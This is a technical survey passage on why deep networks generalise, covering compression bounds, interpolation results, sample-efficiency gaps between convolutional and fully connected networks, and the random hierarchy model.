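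Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge limits to their argument. It applies to two-sided bounds, which rule out a training error far above the true error as well as one far below it. A bound that ruled out only a training error far below the true error could avoid the problem, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. The result also does not exclude success with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this caveat. In the linear example, we could also delete the noisy weights and get a good bound for the few that remain. That bound would not explain why the original classifier works, but it may be enough for someone willing to use the shortened one.

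### A bad interpolating network and a good one

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, studied very large networks with a sigmoid activation. They proved that gradient descent brings the training loss almost to its minimum, but that for some distributions with a smooth target, the mean-square error on new inputs stays at 1/6 or more however large the training set is.

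For example, suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from n points and each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is the average label at each point, which is 0. In a sample of size n, about 37% of the points occur exactly once. At these points, a network that fits the data exactly outputs 1 or −1 instead of 0, so its mean-square error is at least about 0.37.

The lower bound covers any method that fits the training data this closely. The result for gradient descent requires implausibly large networks, with n^37 subnetworks running in parallel even for a single input variable and two hidden layers.

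Zhou and Huo (2022), in *Learning Ability of Interpolating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different kind of network. They start with a convolutional network f that does not interpolate but has a good error bound. Extra layers then add a correction at each training example:

f(x) + Σ (Y_i − f(X_i)) φ_i(x).

Each φ_i is a narrow ridge that equals 1 at X_i and 0 at the other training inputs. The new network fits every label. If no single input has positive probability, the ridges can be made so narrow that new inputs almost never land on them, so its error on new inputs hardly changes.

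| | Kohler and Krzyżak | Zhou and Huo |
|---|---|---|
| Network | fully connected parts, sigmoid | convolutional, ReLU |
| Source of the weights | gradient descent | explicit construction |
| Training loss | almost the minimum | zero |
| Inputs | can be concentrated on finitely many points | no single point has positive probability |
| Mean-square error | at least 1/6 in the worst case | at most of order (ln n)² n^(−1/3) |

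In the coin-flip example, about 63% of new inputs match a training input, so narrowing the ridges would not help. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so Zhou and Huo's assumption is more natural for images. But their theorem shows only that a good interpolating network exists. The same architecture could also reach zero training error with wide ridges, which would spoil many predictions.

Zhou and Huo's rate is also slow. They assume a smoothness r above 2 + d/2, for which the minimax rate is faster than n^(−1/2). At n = 50,000, their bound is about 3 times an unspecified constant, which is uninformative for labels between −1 and 1. However, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) report in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* that suitably regularised large networks trained by gradient descent can come close to the minimax rate, so the negative result of 2019 does not apply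 to all large networks.

*Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, describes harmless interpolation, or "benign overfitting", in similar terms. The fitted function is a simple part that predicts well plus a spiky part that fits the noise. The survey analyses linear regression and simplified two-layer networks, and none of its results shows that depth helps.

### Bounds from compression

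The most successful numerical guarantees depend on how briefly we can describe the trained network. Before seeing the data, give every possible network h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for all h at once. For one fixed network, the true risk exceeds the training loss by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Choosing t so that this equals δP(h), and adding up over all networks, gives a total failure probability of at most δ.

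A network stored in a file of C bits can be assigned a P(h) of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. The small AlexNet takes 44 million bits at 32 bits per weight. With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and zero training error, this gives a bound of 17.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. At one bit per weight, the bound is still 3.1. It falls below 1 only when the file is smaller than about 144,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. A file of 4,000 bits would give a bound of about 0.17.

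Unlike the VC bound, this inequality distinguishes real labels from random ones, because a network that fits the labels can have a short description only if they follow a pattern. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the training images, and the weights P(h) must be divided among networks that fit each one. For a typical random labelling, ln(1/P(h)) is therefore at least about 50,000 ln 10, and the bound is at least 1.07, whatever P we choose.

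Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and coauthors that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The result uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a related method that saves bits by describing a distribution over good networks instead of a single network. Wilson also cites work from 2024 and 2025 that extends such guarantees to language models with up to billions of weights, where the examples are dependent and the loss has no upper limit. These later guarantees are for text, so they do not cover image classifiers.

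In practice, a test set gives a better guarantee than a compression bound. For a fixed network and 10,000 separate test images, the same inequality adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error. However, a compression bound uses the training data alone and identifies a property of the network that is sufficient for a low error. If compression changes the network's predictions, the guarantee applies to the compressed version.

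Wilson uses such results to argue that understanding deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. On this view, a model class can be as large as we like if the training method tends to select simple members that fit the data. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. Large networks also seem to be biased towards simple solutions, since after training they can often be stored in smaller files than small networks can. Wilson calls the reason for this bias an open question.

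Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the argument relies on a preference for simplicity that no theorem justifies. A description is short only relative to a chosen language, and the bound is tight only if networks that fit the data have short descriptions in that language, which is an assumption about images and their labels. The inequality holds for any P fixed in advance, so Wilson is right that established theory can certify a particular trained network. But we learn whether the bound is tight only after training and compressing the network. The theorem does not predict that gradient descent will find a compressible network, or explain why such a network can fit photographs.

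## What convolution and training add beyond approximation

In the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks trained on true labels made far fewer test errors than fully connected networks of about the same size. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) also compared the two on CIFAR-10, using networks with two, four and six layers and many widths. The convolutional networks were clearly more accurate at every number of weights tested.

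A wide enough fully connected network can compute every function that a convolutional network can, and the two kinds have equivalent approximation rates, so expressive power does not explain why fully connected networks need more training examples. An unrestricted learning method could search only among the fully connected networks that imitate convolutional ones, and would then need no more examples than a convolutional network. Any proof that fully connected networks need more data must therefore rely on some property of the training method.

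### Rotating the data

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, found such a property in how training responds to rotations. A rotation here acts on the vector of all d pixel values, so it mixes distant pixels with one another instead of turning the picture. It may also include a reflection.

Consider a linear function w·x, fitted by gradient descent on the squared loss. With step size η, each step replaces w by

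w − η Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i, summed over the training examples.

Suppose a second run uses the rotated inputs Rx_i and starts from Rw. Rotations preserve dot products, so the brackets have the same values as in the first run, and each step gives R times the first run's new weights. The second run's prediction at Rx therefore equals the first run's prediction at x. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, w and Rw have the same distribution, so the two predictions are equal on average even if the second run's starting weights are not rotated.

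A fully connected network of any depth uses its inputs only through dot products with the first layer's weight vectors, so the argument applies to each neuron in that layer. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and any schedule of step sizes. It fails for convolutional networks because a rotated filter is generally neither short nor the same at every position.

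This symmetry alone makes some easy tasks hard. Suppose every input has one non-zero coordinate, in a random position, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of that coordinate. For d = 4, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) has label 1 and (0, 0, −1, 0) has label −1. If the non-zero coordinate of a test input x is zero in every training example, reversing its sign is a reflection that leaves the training set unchanged and turns x into −x. Training therefore gives the same distribution of predictions at x as at −x. Their labels are opposite and equally likely, so the prediction is wrong half the time. With d/2 training examples, at least half the coordinates are zero in every example, so the expected error is at least ¼.

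For d = 784, this means a fully connected network still gets at least a quarter of new inputs wrong after 392 examples. A convolutional layer with a filter of width one multiplies every coordinate by the same weight w. Summing its outputs gives w times the label, so one example is enough to find the right sign for w.

### Comparing the energy in two halves

The main theorem of Li and colleagues widens the gap from d to d². The inputs are vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on which half of the vector has the larger sum of squares. For some fixed error level, every training method with the rotation symmetry needs at least on the order of d² examples. For a two-layer convolutional network, on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) examples are enough to reach any error ε, whatever the value of d.

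The proof uses the fact that rotating a Gaussian vector does not change its distribution. If a method with the rotation symmetry learns this task, it must also learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. If u and v are the two halves of the input, one rotation turns |u|² − |v|² into 2u·v. Rotating v separately then gives 2u·Uv, where U can be any rotation of that half. The method must therefore be able to identify U to a fixed accuracy. U has about d²/8 free angles (392 × 391/2 = 76,636 for d = 784). The inputs contain no information about U, and each label supplies at most one bit, so the number of examples must be at least proportional to d².

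The convolutional network starts with a large advantage because it pools over exactly the two halves that the task compares. During training, it only has to learn to compare the two totals.

Li and colleagues also proved a regression version with explicit constants. The targets have the form α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d², with unknown coefficients and no noise. To bring the mean-square error down to a fraction ε of the target's own mean square, a method with the rotation symmetry needs at least

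(1 − ε) d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, this is about 278,000 examples against 784.

In one experiment, the inputs had 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, and the label indicated whether the first channel had more energy than the second. Convolutional networks with ten channels in their hidden layers consistently outperformed fully connected networks with thousands of neurons per layer. They did so on both Gaussian noise images and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the theorem does not cover the photographs. The experiment does not test whether the gap grows like d², because all the inputs had the same size.

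The popular training method Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. But scrambling the pixels of all images in the same way still makes no difference to a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed starting weights. Li and colleagues showed that this weaker symmetry also makes learning harder. In their example, the task is to tell whether the two white pixels in an otherwise black image are adjacent or have one pixel between them.

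Suppose the white pixels of a test image are at positions i and i + 1, and neither i + 1 nor i + 2 is white in any training image. Swapping positions i + 1 and i + 2 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the test image into one with the opposite label. The method must treat both images alike, so it cannot do better than guessing. It therefore needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of ¼, or 79 for d = 784. A convolutional network needs little more than one example of each kind, so after nine examples it classifies every image correctly with 99% probability.

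### Locality and weight sharing

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that comparing two halves of an input is unlike recognising what an image shows. In a photograph of a cat, the label depends on a local pattern that can appear anywhere in the image, and the rest is background.

Lahoti and colleagues' own task divides an image into k patches of b pixels each, so the image has d = kb pixels. A fixed but unknown pattern of length 1, multiplied by the label (1 or −1), appears in one randomly chosen patch. Every pixel also carries Gaussian noise with variance σ². They compare three networks, each with one hidden layer of k units. In the fully connected network, each unit receives the whole image. In the locally connected network, each unit receives one patch and has its own weights. In the convolutional network, each unit also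 receives one patch, but all units share the same b weights. The activation function sets small values to zero, which removes much of the noise from patches without the pattern.

The table shows how many examples gradient descent and other methods with the corresponding symmetry need, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for a 784-pixel image divided into 49 patches of 16 pixels.

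| Network | Free weights | At least | At most | Examples for 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²b + 1 | σ²k²b | – | at least 38,416σ² |
| Locally connected | kb + 1 | σ²kb | σ²k(k + b) | 784σ² to 3,185σ² |
| Convolutional | b + 1 | – | σ²(k + b) | at most 65σ² |

The number of training examples the fully connected network needs includes two factors of k. One arises because the network must learn which pixels belong together. The other arises because it must learn the pattern separately in each patch, and only one example in k shows the pattern in a given patch. Local connections remove the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second because every example then helps to train the same filter.

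In this example, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 12. The guaranteed factor is kb/(k + b) in both cases. Poggio and colleagues found that locality matters much more than sharing for approximation. In learning, sharing also helps by pooling evidence from different positions.

Real images are less orderly than this, because objects overlap patch boundaries and change appearance, and backgrounds are not independent noise. Lahoti and colleagues also suspect that the k in k + b comes from their analysis of gradient descent, in which case convolution would do even better.

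### When the gradient is too small

The task of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz is difficult because of the computation required, not a shortage of examples. An input has d bits, each 1 or −1, and the label depends only on k consecutive bits at a fixed, unknown position. With d = 784 and k = 10, searching every possible rule could reach an error of 10% with about 7,200 examples, but there are more than 10^300 rules.

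A convolutional network avoids the search by using random filters. For example, the filter (⅓, −⅓, ⅓) with a bias of −⅔, followed by a ReLU, outputs ⅓ on the pattern (1, −1, 1) and zero on the other seven three-bit patterns. With enough random filters, every k-bit pattern has a detector. The label is then a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs at the right position, and finding the output weights is a convex problem.

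For d = 784 and k = 10, about 95,000 random filters are enough to represent every possible rule with 99% probability. To guarantee that gradient descent reaches an error of 0.1, the theorem on training requires about two trillion filters and more than 10^18 examples, ignoring constants. Both numbers grow only like powers of d, so Malach and Shalev-Shwartz count the task as efficiently learnable.

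The result for fully connected networks concerns the product of the k bits. The starting weights do not favour neighbouring positions, so finding this rule is as hard as finding the product of any ten of the 784 bits. There are about 2 × 10^22 ways to choose ten bits, and a random network is almost uncorrelated with nearly all of the resulting products. With 10,000 hidden neurons, the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights has an expected squared length below 10^(−15), so it gives almost no information about how to change them. When k is of order ln d, only a network whose size grows faster than any power of d could have a substantial gradient at the start.

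Lahoti and colleagues point out that this is not a lower bound on the number of examples. The argument depends on finite-precision computers being unable to use such a small gradient. The task also has no shift invariance, because the relevant bits are in fixed positions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that a locally connected network learns the task just as well as a convolutional one, so the result supports locality but not weight sharing.

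### Convolutional classifiers trained by gradient descent

The main error rates for learned classifiers assume a network that minimises the training loss exactly. Kohler, Krzyżak and Sänger removed this assumption in *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent* (2024). Their classifier is a weighted sum of many parallel convolutional networks. Each ends in a max-pooling layer and a small fully connected network, and stochastic gradient descent trains all the weights with the logistic loss.

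If the probability of label 1 follows the hierarchical max-pooling model with one detector and smoothness r ≥ 1, the expected excess risk is at most of order

(ln n)² n^(−min(r/(4r+8), 1/8)),

for images of any size. The exponent doubles, with (ln n)⁴ in front, if this probability is very close to 0 or 1 for nearly all images. When r = 1, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many examples in general and 64 times as many under the extra condition, ignoring logarithms. Kohler and Langer had proved the same rates for an exact minimiser, so replacing it with stochastic gradient descent does not slow the guaranteed rate.

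The number of parallel networks must grow faster than exp(2n^1.5), where n is the number of training images. For 100 images, exp(2n^1.5) is about 10^868. The inner weights start at random values spread uniformly between −exp(√n) and exp(√n), which is between about −22,000 and 22,000 for 100 images. The number of training steps is n² times the number of networks.

These numbers follow from the method of proof. With so many random networks, some almost certainly start close to a good one. The output weights start at zero, and training mainly has to give more weight to the good networks, which is a convex problem. If a step takes the inner weights more than a total distance of 1 from where they started, the algorithm moves them back within that distance. The theorem is therefore closer to a guarantee for random search than to one for the way engineers train convolutional networks.

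### Polynomial size for fully connected networks

Two papers from 2026 replace this exponential size with a power of n, but they cover only fully connected networks and regression. In the April paper on dependent data, Kohler and colleagues add up the outputs of many small parallel networks. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (August 2026) use a single wide network in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*. Before training, they randomly delete all but a fixed number of each neuron's connections to the previous hidden layer. At each training step, they start with a step size of 1/n and halve it until the training loss falls enough or the step size reaches a set minimum. Training stops once the step sizes add up to 1.

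| | Convolutional, 2024 | Fully connected, April 2026 | Fully connected, pruned, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | classification | regression | regression |
| Target | hierarchical max-pooling model | smoothness r | smoothness r |
| Number of parallel networks, or width | above exp(2n^1.5) | a power of n | a power of n |
| The same for n = 100, d = 10, r = 1 | 10^868 | about 10^(6 million) | about 10^(80 billion) |
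| Training steps | n² times the number of networks | at most a power of n | at most a power of n |
| Error rate | same as for an exact minimiser | minimax, apart from a factor n^ε for any ε > 0 | minimax, apart from a power of ln n |

For 100 examples, the polynomial sizes are much larger than the exponential size because their powers are high. With d = 10 and r = 1, the August theorem requires a width of more than n^(40 billion). Its error bound also contains the factor (ln n)^163, which is about 10^186 for a million examples. The results are important as theory because they bound approximation, estimation and optimisation error together, but they give no useful guarantee for a network of practical size.

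The pruned network works reasonably well when it is small. The August paper tested it on a regression problem with one input variable, using four layers, 2,000 neurons per layer and eight connections per neuron. With 100 examples and the higher of two noise levels, its median squared error over 50 samples was 0.0086. Ordinary networks with three and five hidden layers had errors of 0.0136 and 0.0146, and a smoothing spline, a classical method for such problems, had an error of 0.0076. With 400 examples and less noise, the ordinary five-layer network had an error of 0.0014 and the pruned network 0.0018.

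Both 2026 papers also give a version of their result for inputs on a low-dimensional manifold, where the manifold's dimension replaces d in the exponent. The August paper allows inputs slightly off the manifold. Compositional targets are harder, and in April Kohler and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether gradient descent can benefit from compositional structure in regression unless the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

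### The random hierarchy model

Experiments on artificial data suggest that deep networks benefit from compositional structure. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates inputs from their labels. Each label can turn into any of m different strings of s symbols. Each symbol can turn into any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for l levels, which produces an input of length d = s^l. With s = m = 2, for example, a label might become "de" or "fd", and "d" might become "gh" or "ig". Cagnetta and colleagues choose the rules at random, ensuring that no string can come from two different symbols, and then fix them. Strings that come from the same symbol are called synonyms.

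The inputs fill no low-dimensional surface in some versions of the model, and changing one symbol can change the label, so neither a small intrinsic dimension nor smoothness makes the task easy. With K classes, Cagnetta and colleagues found that convolutional networks with l + 1 layers learn it from about

n = K m^l

examples, where learning means an error below a tenth of that from random guessing. With K = m = 8, s = 2 and l = 3, this is about 4,100 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The formula is a power of d when m and s are fixed. Fully connected networks with more than l layers gave similar results, so the escape from exponential growth comes from depth and not from convolution. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with d, although the published test of this used inputs of only four symbols.

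The formula can be explained by counting. Synonyms have the same meaning, so they occur equally often in each class, and a learner can recognise them by their class frequencies. Let v be the number of different symbols at each level. For a given class, m^l sequences of choices produce the mv possible strings at one position in the input, an average of m^l/(mv) sequences per string. Because the rules are random, this number varies between strings by about its square root, which is a relative variation of √(mv/m^l). Among n examples, about n/(Kmv) have a given class and a given string at that position, so the relative sampling error is √(Kmv/n). The sampling error equals the variation between strings when n = Km^l. With fewer examples, it is larger than the frequency differences between strings that are not synonyms, so the learner cannot reliably detect them.

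Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that the networks begin to treat synonyms alike at this number of examples. In a simplified network that takes a single gradient step, weight sharing does not reduce this number. Averaging over all positions reduces the sampling error, but it weakens the signal by the same factor because the link between a string and the label differs between positions. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, the pattern has the same meaning everywhere, so weight sharing helps.

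Changing the data or the training method removes the advantage of depth. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The labels still have the same hierarchical form, so a small network can represent them.

Deep networks also need exponentially many examples in the "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move from their starting values and the network learns no new features. The guarantees of Kohler and colleagues apply to training in which the inner weights also stay close to their starting values, so these guarantees are unlikely to explain why deep networks succeed on this model.

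For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues set K = 10 and l = 3 and let m range from 5 to 15. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose reasonable values for m and l rather than measuring them. With l = 4, the formula gives 6,000 to 500,000 images.

### Learning the hierarchy one layer at a time

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model from about m^l examples, up to factors that, in the case they checked, grow more slowly than any power of d. The network's width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial in d.

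Training starts with the layer nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first string at its level, without using the layers above. The nonlinear part of each layer consists of fixed random features, so training only has to find a linear map, which is a convex problem. The trained layer outputs approximate class probabilities for each string. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so the next layer can treat them as one symbol without access to the hidden symbol. Convolution applies the map learned at the first position to all the others.

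The proof assumes that strings with different meanings have noticeably different class probabilities, which the counting argument uses as its signal. Ren and colleagues showed that this holds with high probability for nearly random rules when m, s and v are of order ln d. The method also requires knowing s and where each string begins, and it trains one layer at a time, which practitioners rarely do. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that layer-by-layer training of residual networks learns another class of hierarchical models. According to Ren and colleagues, the algorithm in that paper receives the correct intermediate results during training, while their own receives only inputs and labels.

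Cagnetta and colleagues compared how many examples deep and shallow networks need. Ren and colleagues proved that deep networks need few, but the claim that shallow networks need exponentially many still rests on heuristic arguments and experiments.
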